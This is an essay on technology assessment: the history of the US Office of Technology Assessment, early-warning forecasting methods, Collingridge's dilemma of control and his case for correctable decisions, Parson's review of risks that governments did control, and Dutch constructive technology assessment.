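# Early-Warning Technology Assessment, Its Critics, and the Assessment of AI

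## Forecasting a technology's side effects for lawmakers

Technology assessment (TA) is the systematic study of a technology's actual or possible effects on society, done to inform decisions about the technology. The practice took shape in the United States in the late 1960s, when some members of Congress wanted warning of the harm that new machines and chemicals might do. The best-known TA body was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress authorised in 1972 and closed in 1995. Several European parliaments set up similar offices. Critics have doubted from the beginning that anyone could foresee what a technology would do to a society, and they still do as the practice is applied to artificial intelligence.

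Joseph Coates, an early practitioner, described TA as a class of policy studies with an emphasis on consequences that are "unintended, indirect or delayed", one of several definitions given by van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues in *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (1998). Such a consequence is called a second-order impact when it follows from a technology's direct effects. The direct effect of cash machines, for example, is that customers can withdraw money without a teller. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1985) described less direct effects. As networks of machines spread, legal limits on where a bank could operate mattered less, and food shops and other retailers gained a way into financial services. A bank that installed a machine to shorten its queues may have intended neither. Early-warning TA, also called awareness TA, is the 1970s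 form of the practice, in which analysts try to forecast such effects soon enough for policymakers to act before harm occurs.

### Two aims in one office

Congress came to TA through an older complaint about the technical advice it received. In the early 1960s the federal research budget was growing fast, and members of both parties felt that they had to take the executive branch's word on technical matters. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska objected in 1963 that committees often depended on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. That year a House subcommittee on science, under the Connecticut Democrat Emilio Daddario, began to look for better advice. The historian Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, shows that Daddario also wanted from the start to manage the side effects of technology, above all the damage to the environment.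 He expected most of the remedies to come from better use of technology.

The subcommittee set out this second interest in an October 1966 report, the first publication to use the term "technology assessment". The subcommittee listed harmful side effects of technology, including technological unemployment, toxic pesticides, pollution, exhausted resources, radioactive waste, and the loss of liberty to electronic snooping and data banks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day*. It concluded that Congress needed an "early warning" system for both the good and the bad results of technology.

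A bill followed in 1967, proposing a governing board of five members, all from the public. Over the next five years, members of Congress cut the public's share to seven of 13 seats in one bill of 1970, four of 11 in 1971, and none in the final Act, according to the legislative history in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*. Advisers disagreed about how much the public should matter. The National Academy of Sciences wanted stand-in representatives for interests too scattered or weak to find their own spokesmen. The National Academy of Engineering preferred task forces of experts, who would hear the affected parties without representing them.

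Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, raised a more basic objection during the hearings of 1969 and 1970. He told the subcommittee that TA might be useless, harmful and even impossible. He argued that human societies were too complex and interconnected for any committee to determine a technology's direct and derivative effects, "even in the past". Congress should instead supply the missing market by charging each polluter a fee. A fee has a clear advantage over a forecast because the government needs to measure only current discharges. But it doesn't work for harms that are still unrecognised or can't be measured, which were the ones Daddario hoped to catch.

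Daddario replied, with some heat, that Ruff had mistaken assessment for "another form of rule and regulation", which the committee did not intend. He said Congress had to recognise the implications of complicated technical ventures to write effective programmes. His reply addressed the fear of regulation but did not answer Ruff's point about knowledge. That fear was spreading in industry, where critics had begun to joke about "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". Kunkle finds that Daddario and his allies afterwards spoke less about steering technology and more about giving Congress its own information.

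By the House debate of February 1972, the argument that Congress needed its own source of advice had nearly displaced the argument for early warning. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect control seven votes on the proposed board to Congress's four, and won an amendment that gave every seat to members of Congress. The House then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, and President Nixon signed it that October. Kunkle judges that the bill would have failed without the promise of advice independent of the president. The Act still included the warning function. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes it as saying that OTA's basic function was to provide "early indications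 of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

### How an early-warning assessment proceeds

Analysts first define the technology by specifying which devices, uses and period they will consider. Then they forecast its development. If the technology has been in use for some time, they can extend a trend, as engineers did with Moore's Law on the number of components on a chip. A new technology has no trend to extend, so analysts may have to use the growth curve of an older product, a method that van den Ende and colleagues call highly speculative.

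The alternative is to ask experts. In a Delphi study, the organisers question each expert separately, circulate the answers without names, and let the experts revise their estimates. This prevents experts from deferring to the most senior person, but it doesn't remove biases they share. Van den Ende and colleagues report that experts tend to be too optimistic about the next five to ten years, partly because many have a stake in their field, and too pessimistic about the next 20 to 50 years.

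Cross-impact analysis takes account of the fact that events depend on one another. Experts estimate the chance of each event given that another does or does not happen, and the analyst combines the estimates. For two events A and B the rule is

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A).

In a made-up example, experts give cheap machine vision a 60% chance of arriving within ten years. They give almost unstaffed factories a 30% chance if machine vision arrives and a 5% chance if it does not. The overall chance of such factories is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%. The arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are all opinions, and it leaves out any event that nobody thought of.

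Next the analysts identify impacts, which is the least developed step of the method. Van den Ende and colleagues found that assessors used few elaborate techniques and relied mostly on expert interviews, brainstorming and common sense, sometimes with a checklist to avoid missing a whole field of effects. Specialists then analyse the impacts, with economists studying effects on jobs and toxicologists studying effects on health.

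Someone still has to combine the findings into an overall judgment, and no technical rule determines how many lost jobs a safer workplace is worth. OTA usually dealt with this by writing several policy options, each based on different values (more government intervention in one, more reliance on the market in another), and recommending none of them.

### The 1984 study of factory automation

The Office of Technology Assessment's study of computerised manufacturing illustrates the full procedure. It grew out of a public workshop on robotics in 1981. The Joint Economic Committee, two Senate committees and a House subcommittee on labour standards requested the assessment. The staff recruited 24 advisers, including managers from IBM and Deere, officials of the United Auto Workers and the machinists' union, and university researchers. They held a workshop on labour markets in July 1982, commissioned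 a survey of training programmes that August, and published interim findings in *Automation and the Workplace* in March 1983. They also drew on 18 case studies, four about working conditions and 14 about education and training. The final report, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, came out in April 1984, about three years after the 1981 workshop.

The staff studied only "programmable automation", meaning machines that a user can reprogram for different tasks, in factories that make separate items, from bolts to aircraft. That covered computer-aided design, robots, numerically controlled machine tools, flexible manufacturing systems that link such machines under one computer, and the full integration of design, production and management. They used the opinions of technical experts to draw up a timetable of unsolved problems that ran past the year 2000. They thought many important advances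 would come in the 1990s, but factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years.

Their forecast for jobs was cautious. Automation would not greatly change national employment during the 1980s, because few firms would use it on a large scale so soon. It would worsen unemployment in the metalworking regions around the Great Lakes and in the Middle Atlantic states. In the longer run, demand would rise for engineers, technicians and repairers, and fall for clerks, labourers and machine operatives. The staff admitted that they could infer only the direction of change from their data. They also gave weight to working conditions, which most discussions of robots had neglected. In the factories they visited, workers on the new systems reported boredom when the machines ran well, and maintenance crews were under heavy stress because downtime was so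 expensive.

The staff gave Congress four strategies to choose from: leave policy as it was, promote the technology, invest first in training and working conditions, or do both at once. They listed drawbacks for each. Promoting the technology alone, for instance, might help firms survive foreign competition but still leave the government with the cost of helping displaced workers.

The forecast of slow adoption held up. American industry had 37,000 robots in 1991, against 176,000 in Japan (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, 1991). That was roughly one robot for every 240 of the 8.8 million operatives OTA had counted in American manufacturing in 1980. Robots were only one of the five technologies, but the figure is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers in that decade. Growth stayed gradual afterwards. The industry's trade association estimated that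 there were 53,000 robots at the start of 1995 (WardsAuto, *Record robot sales*, 1995) and some 158,000 a decade later (Assembly, *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*).

OTA's forecasts were less accurate about the firms that made the machines. Its staff expected the market for programmable automation to keep growing rapidly, and said foreign competition might limit American producers "in the long term". Foreign competition did limit them, in about five years. Shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to less than $150.6 million in 1989, while imports doubled, according to the federal *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* of 1991. By 1989 imports held at least 62.7% of the market.

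The long-run forecasts about occupations are much harder to judge. A firm that buys robots often redesigns its products and reorganises its plant at the same time. OTA's staff warned that the further such changes went, the harder it would be to attribute any job losses to automation itself. Ruff had told Daddario something similar about the past.

### An office that answered requests

All of those committees had requested the automation study, which was how OTA assessments normally began. The Act allowed committee chairmen, the governing board, or the director in consultation with the board to start an assessment. On paper, then, the director could warn of a problem that no committee had asked about. Kunkle's history explains why this seldom happened.

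The board consisted of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and its members guarded their authority. At its first joint meeting with OTA's advisory council of outside experts, in January 1974, the experts began to suggest subjects to study. Mosher stopped them, saying Congress "would immediately rebel" if the office seemed to be making policy. OTA surveyed congressional staff about their priorities instead. Senator Edward Kennedy requested the first study, on whether generic drugs could replace branded ones, because he needed it for his own subcommittee. The board approved it without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

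Daddario was the first director, and he depended on the same chairmen. His successor, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist, drew up his own list of priorities and stayed scarcely a year. John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979, went back to asking the committees what they needed and stayed for 14 years. In the mid-1980s OTA opposed the Reagan administration's position on missile defence, and the administration accused it of exposing defence secrets. The charge did not hold up, but the office largely avoided such disputes afterwards.

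OTA did well as a source of advice. In the 1984 fiscal year it served more than 64 committees and subcommittees with 143 staff posts, a budget of $14.65 million and help from about 1,200 outside experts, on subjects as different as airport delays and the space programme. Over its life it produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. But committees requested studies of problems they already suspected, so no chairman would ask about a second-order impact that nobody had noticed. The 1966 report had most emphasized the need to tell Congress about impacts of this kind.

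OTA's usefulness did not protect it from critics in Congress, who called its reports slow, costly or biased and said, above all, that other agencies could do the work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy* gave a reasonable answer to that last point, explaining that the General Accounting Office evaluated programmes already running and the Congressional Research Service supplied quick information, whereas OTA studied technical questions in more depth. Kunkle, writing when the office was under threat of closure, thought this argument left it without a good option. The new Republican majority would refuse OTA a bolder role, but if the office promised quicker and more modest advice, it would become a second Congressional Research Service and lose its reason to exist.

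Congress removed OTA's funding in 1995 as part of a wider effort to shrink the government, and the office closed on 29 September. The law that created OTA is still in force, so reviving it would mainly require money and a newly appointed board. Some have sought a revival again since 2025.

### How good the forecasts were

Comparisons of older forecasts with events give Ruff considerable support. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions made by Americans in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a problem for early-warning TA because its value lies in predicting effects. Technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not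 improve it at all, which weakens the case for methods that rely on asking specialists. However, the predictions Wise checked predate TA, so they cannot show how much an organised assessment improves on individual guesses.

Later forecasters did not do noticeably better. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that judges rated fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, with wide differences between fields. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) cites the historian Jill Lepore, who reviewed a set of forecasts from 1968. She found that most of the machines had arrived, and that most had had consequences "wildly different" from those expected. One contributor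 to the set, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, correctly predicted that text and pictures would be transmitted on the scale of the telephone, but added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." A year later Pierce advised Daddario's subcommittee that experts must make the assessments.

Van den Ende and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such forecasts fail. First, the technology may not be widely adopted. In 1970, Harold Dewhurst used a model of how products rise and decline to predict that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibres as the reinforcing cord in tyres, but it never caught on. Second, society may change around the technology. The 1973 oil crisis made many assessments worthless, including some whose authors had hardly seen that their subject depended on energy. Third, people may use a device in ways its makers did not plan. Telephone companies first offered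 their product for business, but it became especially important for social conversation.

The telephone is also the best case for the other side. *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), which the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool called a retrospective technology assessment, compares early expectations of the telephone with what followed. Elon University's history of the telephone points out that the hopes and fears Pool collected closely resemble those that people later voiced about newer media. Some of the forecasts were good. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell advised the organisers of a new telephone company on its direction and described a network of lines connecting homes and offices through a central exchange. Journalists and reformers wrongly hoped that the telephone would defeat crime, but neither the system's developers nor the police had predicted that it would.

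Pool's work counts against Ruff's strongest claim because it shows that a patient historian can trace at least some of a technology's effects after the event. It is weaker evidence that a government office can predict them. Bell was describing a system that he and his partners meant to build, and their money helped make his forecast come true. OTA also succeeded in forecasting how people would use a technology. In 1984 its staff expected customers to do much of their banking from terminals at home, with little need to visit a branch. The effect of home banking on towns that lost their branches is a second-order effect, and the record of forecasting such effects is much poorer.

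During the 1970s and 1980s, many practitioners responded by giving up the attempt to cover every effect. They chose the few that seemed most relevant and stopped claiming to be objective. Van den Ende and colleagues divide the field into four types. Awareness TA provides early warnings. Strategic TA helps a particular actor, such as a ministry, work out its own policy. Constructive TA involves more of the affected parties in design decisions. In backcasting, analysts describe a desirable future and work back to the steps that might lead there. A Dutch government programme started from a sustainable world fifty years ahead and concluded that technology or human activity would have to become 20 times as eco-efficient. David Collingridge went further in 1980, arguing that policymakers should stop relying on forecasts of a technology's effects and keep their decisions easy to correct.

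## Collingridge's case for decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, agreed with the critics that nobody could reliably predict what a new technology would do to a society, but he wanted to know how people could control technology anyway. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can avoid a technology's harm only if they know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and are able to change it. He thought these two conditions rarely hold together. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control.

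Collingridge's example was the motor car in 1908. Governments could then have easily changed the design and use of cars, as Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), but they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Hansard (1908) records that a peer complained in the House of Lords that summer about dust in country districts. In the Commons, Harold Cox suggested banning from the public highway any vehicle that could exceed 15 miles an hour on the level, because fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces. Such a rule would have been far easier to impose in 1908 than later, but Cox was responding to harms that were already visible.

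Collingridge did not conclude that societies cannot steer technology, though the dilemma taken alone could suggest it. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), point out that he went on to criticise the dilemma and propose ways of keeping a technology controllable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes that he never called the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), write that many writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his argument.

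Croy states the dilemma as a formal argument. Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its effects early or react to them as they appear. Early prediction is unreliable, and by the time the effects appear the technology has become rigid, so neither approach works. Rejecting this conclusion requires showing that prediction can work or that the rigidity is avoidable. Early-warning TA was an attempt to make prediction work, and *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) still lists early prediction as a way out, alongside flexible regulation. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and looked for ways to avoid the rigidity.

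### Choosing without a complete list of outcomes

In the usual theory of rational choice, a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability p and a value v, and adds up the products:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

One way to choose between options is to list the possible outcomes of each, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total. This works when the outcomes are known but uncertain, such as collisions. It doesn't work when the list is incomplete, because an outcome that nobody has thought of is left out of the total. Someone assessing the car in 1908 could have put odds on collisions and dust, but not on harm from leaded petrol, which did not yet exist. Collingridge called a choice made with an incomplete list a decision under ignorance, and held that choices about new technologies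 are usually like this.

He took his answer from the philosopher Karl Popper, a fallibilist who held that scientists can never prove a theory and make progress by discovering where their theories fail. Collingridge applied the same idea to policy. No amount of analysis can justify a decision in advance if nobody can list what may happen, but policymakers can still choose an option whose faults will come to light soon and be easy to correct. Collingridge opposed what he called the justificationist model, in which a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling add that this model puts officials under strong pressure to play down what they do not know.

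Collingridge wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people can easily discover that a decision was mistaken and correct it. He treated corrigibility as equivalent to two other aims, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open. AI safety researchers instead use the word for AI systems that do not resist correction.

### Comparing options by their mistakes

Analysts using Collingridge's approach ask what would happen if each option turned out to be wrong. They estimate the monitoring cost (the expense of looking for errors), the error cost (the loss a mistake causes while it lasts), the response time (how long a correction takes to work) and the control cost (the expense of applying the remedy). A decision is highly corrigible if all four are low. When nobody can predict the control cost, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs, so that abandoning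 a mistake wastes little money.

Monitoring has to continue after the decision. Collingridge used the term to mean scrutinizing "a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error", which is broader than checking whether a system does its job. He also wanted decision-makers to keep several technologies available so that they would not depend on any one. A system of many small units usually leaves more choices open than one with a few very large ones, but it loses economies of scale.

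An invented example shows what that trade involves. A city needs more drinking water and is considering a new treatment process. Plan A is one large plant, which commits 100 million at once. Plan B is ten small plants at 12 million each, built one a year. Any serious fault in the process would show after three years.

| | Process is sound | Process is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | costs 100 million | loses 100 million |
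| Plan B | costs 120 million | loses 36 million |

If p is the chance that the process is faulty, plan A costs 100 million either way, and plan B costs on average

120 × (1 − p) + 36 × p = 120 − 84p.

Plan B is cheaper on average when 120 − 84p is less than 100, or when p is above 20/84 (about 24%). The small plants are therefore a kind of insurance, costing the city 20 million more if the process is sound and saving it 64 million if it isn't. This calculation leaves out one drawback of plan B, the ten-year wait for the city's full supply.

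### How decisions become hard to correct

A decision that is easy to correct at first may become hard to correct later. The most common reason is entrenchment, in which people build so much around a technology that changing it means changing many other things too. For example, a government that wanted to do without cars today would also have to change roads, delivery services and towns laid out for drivers.

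Collingridge found a less obvious trap in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast demand on the high side to be safe, and build large power stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so demand rises towards the forecast and the planners seem to have been right. Small local plants and energy saving look risky by comparison, because planners think of error as failing to supply the demand they have predicted. The circle is also a reason for caution in judging forecasts by whether they came true, because a power company, like Bell with his telephone network, can help to bring about what it predicts.

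Competition between firms or countries also makes correction harder. Once everyone assumes that a particular design is the future, rivals work on improving it and stop exploring alternatives.

Experts can be another obstacle. Collingridge thought they tended to be too optimistic, too narrowly technical and too close to the large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling describe what he called the Kehoe problem, after the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. Kehoe so dominated the field that his findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. When one person's judgment settles a question, few others are able to find an error in it. Collingridge therefore wanted experts to disagree in public, and saw nothing wrong with scientists advocating a policy. On this view, growing agreement among experts in a Delphi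 study is not obviously a good sign, because the organisers may be removing a disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

The last obstacle is scale. The warning signs are a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap to run once built, but they are slow and expensive to change if they turn out to be mistakes. He concluded that governments should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. He was following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who had argued that small changes, with the affected groups continually adjusting to one another, prevent the worst errors of central planning. Genus and Stirling infer from this that governments should also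 not use subsidies or tax breaks to pick a winning technology.

### Whether corrigibility is worth its price

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy thinks this admission undoes the argument. In the water example, plan B is the better choice only if the chance of a fault is above 24%, but Collingridge had said that nobody could assign such probabilities to a new technology. Without them, the city cannot tell whether spending 20 million on flexibility is sensible.

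The difficulty extends to the other figures in the example. If the fault took six years to show instead of three, plan B would lose 72 million and would be cheaper only when the chance of a fault exceeded about 42%. If it took nine years, plan B would lose 108 million and would never be cheaper. Damage to the public lowers the threshold. If a faulty process also caused 200 million of harm at full size, and 60 million with three small plants running, plan B would be worth choosing at any chance above about 9%. So the city needs some idea of how long the fault will stay hidden and how bad it will be. Croy makes this point about the car, arguing that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or the cost of the error.

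Croy also objects that mistakes, though inevitable, may be rare or trivial, in which case a costly system for correcting them is a waste. Keeping options open is a vague goal, in Croy's view, because every decision closes some options and opens others. People want more good options, and they can't identify those without some prediction. Sometimes speed also matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

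Collingridge had answered part of this in a later book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982). He imagined a controller choosing between two systems to steer through an unpredictable environment. The controller cannot know what either system will earn, but can see how quickly each one responds and how much an adjustment costs. He wrote that flexibility "is thus to be judged from the system itself". In the water example, plan B risks 12 million at a time and plan A risks 100 million, and we can see this without knowing what might go wrong with the process.

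This answers only half of the objection. It shows that people can rank options by flexibility without a forecast, and that ranking is enough to decide when the more flexible option costs no more. When it costs more, they need a reason to think the extra money is worth spending, and Croy is right that this takes some prediction. But it takes much less than early-warning TA required. The city needs a rough idea of how often projects of this kind fail and how long their faults stay hidden, which it may get from past cases, but it does not have to predict which fault will appear. Genus and Stirling suggest that avoiding big mistakes may require knowledge about a class of similar decisions. A failure rate above 24% would not be surprising, given the poor record of the forecasts that Wise checked, though a plan can survive a wrong forecast.

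Croy's case study fits this division. He compared teaching programs that make decisions with programs that give teachers better information and leave the decisions to them. He judged the second kind easier to correct, because teachers can adapt to situations that nobody planned for. He could judge this from the design of the programs, without forecasting their social effects. But to show that the flexibility was worth having, he relied on experience with educational television, radio and earlier teaching software, which had often disappointed and had threatened some of the values that schools were meant to protect.

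Croy's more modest alternative to Collingridge's rule is that developers who know very little should pursue a varied set of designs, some of them corrigible, and narrow the set as they learn. He also rejects the sharp division between an early period of ignorance and a late period of rigidity. The electric car of 1990 was a new technology, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car had been in 1908.

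Other critics worry about what would happen if governments followed the advice. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that strict criteria of corrigibility could stop the development of new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling, who are more sympathetic, concede that small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for large changes quickly. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) adds that in practice flexibility often amounts to no more than a periodic review. It also points out that people need some early knowledge to see that a technology will become entrenched, which is close to Croy's complaint.

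### Risks that governments did control

Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article of about 2016, that governments have since fared better than the dilemma would suggest. He says rich democracies have limited many risks from technology, for reasons that vary between groups of cases.

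In the largest group, the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. A new factory process still burns fuel and produces waste, and chemists can often predict the effects of both without understanding much else about the process. Parson writes, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Regulation still usually came late. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to reduce their emissions. Parson counts this as a success because regulation did eventually control the harm, but admits that such success depends on the environment being able to withstand the delay.

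Nuclear power and civil aviation form another group. Their worst accidents are rare and hard to analyse in advance, but the people in charge built precaution into the equipment, training and routines. They could do this because there were relatively few facilities, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. Parson reports that projected radiation deaths are zero for Three Mile Island and round to zero among the public for Fukushima, although the evacuation there killed about 50 people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people in the short term and may eventually kill some 4,000 through cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

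This is a problem for Collingridge's argument, because he saw nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma. Reactors have all the features he warned against, and their operators have mostly kept them safe by adding layers of protection instead of making the technology easy to abandon. But the figures do not refute his argument, because they measure only deaths, and he was also concerned with the money and years lost when a large project proves to be a mistake. Parson himself says that a few decades may be too short to judge such rare disasters, and that the disposal of the most dangerous waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons remain serious risks.

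Some of the most extreme possible harms have come from scientific research, including early work on recombinant DNA, experiments to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders. Scientists knew very little about the risks in these cases, and experts disagreed about whether there was any danger. But most of the researchers belonged to small, close communities, and public funders could stop the work. Moratoriums halted both the DNA and flu research while experts assessed the risks. No catastrophe followed the DNA or collider work, and Parson says this may reflect good management or good luck.

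Control was slower and more contentious when scientists discovered a new way for something to do harm. Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, decades after engineers had learned what exhaust contained. In the 1970s Molina and Rowland found that chlorofluorocarbons, which people had thought harmless, were destroying the ozone layer. Industry already depended on these products, so the findings met opposition as well as honest doubt. Such cases also make Parson's scheme less useful as a guide to the future. Before 1974, for example, an assessor might well have placed chlorofluorocarbons among the familiar risks.

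Parson also expects trouble when harm depends mostly on how people respond to a technology. Smartphones, for instance, affect road safety through drivers' behaviour. The last difficult case is technologies with no clear boundary, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Each name covers many different activities, so a rule that relies on the name may restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

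For these hard cases, Parson wants regulators to speculate more freely about how people might use a new capability and to intervene earlier, if necessary by restricting research. Since regulators would be acting on weak evidence, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learn. Parson still relies on some prediction, and wants rules as well as technology to be correctable. The proposal would move some authority from elected bodies to technical experts, which Parson acknowledges as a drawback. Collingridge trusted experts less. He wanted interest groups to share power over a technology, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to decide which groups a technology affected or how the weaker ones would gain influence. Practitioners of constructive TA worked on part of this problem by bringing affected groups into the design process.

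## Assessing a technology while it is being designed

In 1984 the Dutch government asked for a new kind of TA. It wanted assessors to do less expert forecasting, help people work out what they needed from a technology, and stay involved while others made decisions about it. Two years later it set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), which supported the early work on constructive TA (CTA). CTA practitioners bring users, affected groups and regulators into the design process to change the technology itself.

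Proponents of constructive technology assessment (CTA) thought that earlier forms of technology assessment began too late. In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (2001), the historian Schot explains that experts and citizens had usually assessed options that engineers had already designed, so they could influence public policy but not the technology. By that stage the engineers had also made social choices, often without noticing. Engineers who design a ticket machine that takes only bank cards, for example, assume that every passenger has a bank account. In an encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, Schot calls a set of assumptions like this a script. CTA practitioners want people other than the engineers to see the script and challenge it while it is still easy to change.

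This places the assessment in the early period of Collingridge's dilemma. Schot doesn't expect the participants to predict every effect of a technology. He concludes that people should keep looking for effects during both design and use, and that designs should leave room for later changes. Collingridge gave much the same advice. One of Schot's examples is a waste disposal site designed so that engineers could reduce the risk at later stages. This gave them and local groups time to negotiate what counted as safe.

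### How a constructive assessment proceeds

The organisers begin by mapping the people involved. Schot distinguishes three groups. Technology actors develop the technology or invest in it, societal actors such as users, workers and citizens experience its effects, and regulating actors make the rules. A government agency may belong to any of these groups. Someone has to arrange contact between them, and this is often a TA body, a ministry or a consumer organisation. Van den Ende and colleagues add that the map can cover the origins of an innovation, what each group expects of it and the critical episodes in its development.

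Next, the organisers bring the groups together before the design is settled. Ordinary market research does not do this. Carmakers invite drivers to try a new model and fill in a questionnaire, and if it covers only comfort, speed and acceleration, drivers will seem to want only more of those. Consulting the public separately is not enough either. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic and produced several feasible schemes, but the traffic engineers did not attend, so the two groups could not respond to each other.

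The organisers may then write scenarios of how design and use could shape each other. In the 2000s, analysts in the Dutch nanotechnology programme NanoNed did this for food packaging. Producers and shops were holding back because they did not know how consumers would react or what regulators would require. In one scenario, nanotechnology found only a few specialised uses. In another, the prospect of strict safety rules drove small firms away, while large firms welcomed the certainty. In the third, a consortium persuaded consumer organisations and risk researchers to join by offering them some influence over the product. Participants use the scenarios to find out how others might respond to their plans. Unlike forecasters, they do not have to decide which scenario is most likely.

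Developers revise the design after these discussions, and the groups meet again as the work goes on. In a Dutch project on sustainable washing, producers, consumers and experts on textiles and washing machines discussed and refined images of future laundry, and tested the public's reaction in a large survey.

### Forcing, protecting and aligning

*The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) identifies three general strategies: technology forcing, strategic niche management and loci for alignment.

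In technology forcing, a regulator sets a requirement that existing products cannot meet and leaves developers to work out how to meet it. In 1990, for example, California required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of large carmakers' 1998 sales in the state. Schot accepts forcing as a form of CTA if it gets developers, users and regulators to respond to one another, even if they never meet. Forcing still depends on a forecast of what engineers can achieve. California withdrew the 1998 target in 1996, after carmakers argued that suitable batteries were not ready.

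Strategic niche management means giving an immature technology a protected space where people can use and improve it before it has to compete. Van den Ende and colleagues cite experiments with electric cars in the United States and the Netherlands. The small scale of such experiments also limits the damage from mistakes, as Collingridge recommended.

Loci for alignment are places, such as an organisation or a regular meeting, where groups that normally work apart can adjust to one another. NOTA's car-recycling project of about 1990 is an example. The analysts found that one network of people designed cars and another dismantled them. Designers wanted cars that were lighter, safer, better styled and less prone to corrosion, and they were turning to new materials to reduce weight. Dismantlers wanted to recover parts and materials and send less to the dump, which the new materials made harder.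 The project got the two networks talking and led to changes in the design process. Van den Ende and colleagues say only that this contributed to a solution, so the project is better evidence that CTA can uncover a conflict than that it can resolve one.

### Three criteria and three Dutch cases

Schot judges constructive technology assessment by anticipation, reflexivity and social learning. Anticipation means looking for possible social effects early and regularly. Reflexivity means that those involved can examine their own assumptions and treat technical and social design as one process. Social learning has two levels. In first-order learning, people get better at stating what users and regulators already want and at designing for it. In second-order learning, they question those wants. Telephone companies, for example, at first discouraged chatting as frivolous and were slow to see it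 as a market.

NOTA was Schot's first case. Its PRISMA project encouraged firms to adopt cleaner technology. Some firms began to measure their environmental impacts regularly and to see environmental improvement as a business opportunity, which showed some anticipation and learning. But the firms did not involve users or environmental groups in more radical designs, and they increasingly chose small, easily adopted changes. Schot found that the project did not develop reflexivity, since the organisers' checklist of barriers kept technical and social matters apart. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA became the Rathenau Institute, took Parliament as its main client and gave CTA less attention. In 1993 it organised a three-day debate on transgenic animals in which 15 lay people questioned experts, a format that can inform legislators but does not give the public a part in design.

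The second case was the Dutch programme that worked back from a sustainable world fifty years ahead. At least one of its main initiators conceived it as CTA, but most of its projects left out users and citizens. The managers felt they had to offer promising products because only businesses could provide lasting funds. They dealt with social questions in a small separate programme.

A project on protein foods to replace meat came closer to the idea. Firms, universities, supermarkets, and consumer and environmental organisations met three times. The discussions showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and several firms and universities began new research. Schot credits the project with anticipation, some reflexivity and first-order learning. He found no second-order learning, because the participants sought consensus and never discussed the values people attach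 to food. Yet he also reports an evaluation that found the participants had reconsidered their own assumptions. That sounds very like second-order learning, so applying the criteria evidently involves a good deal of judgment.

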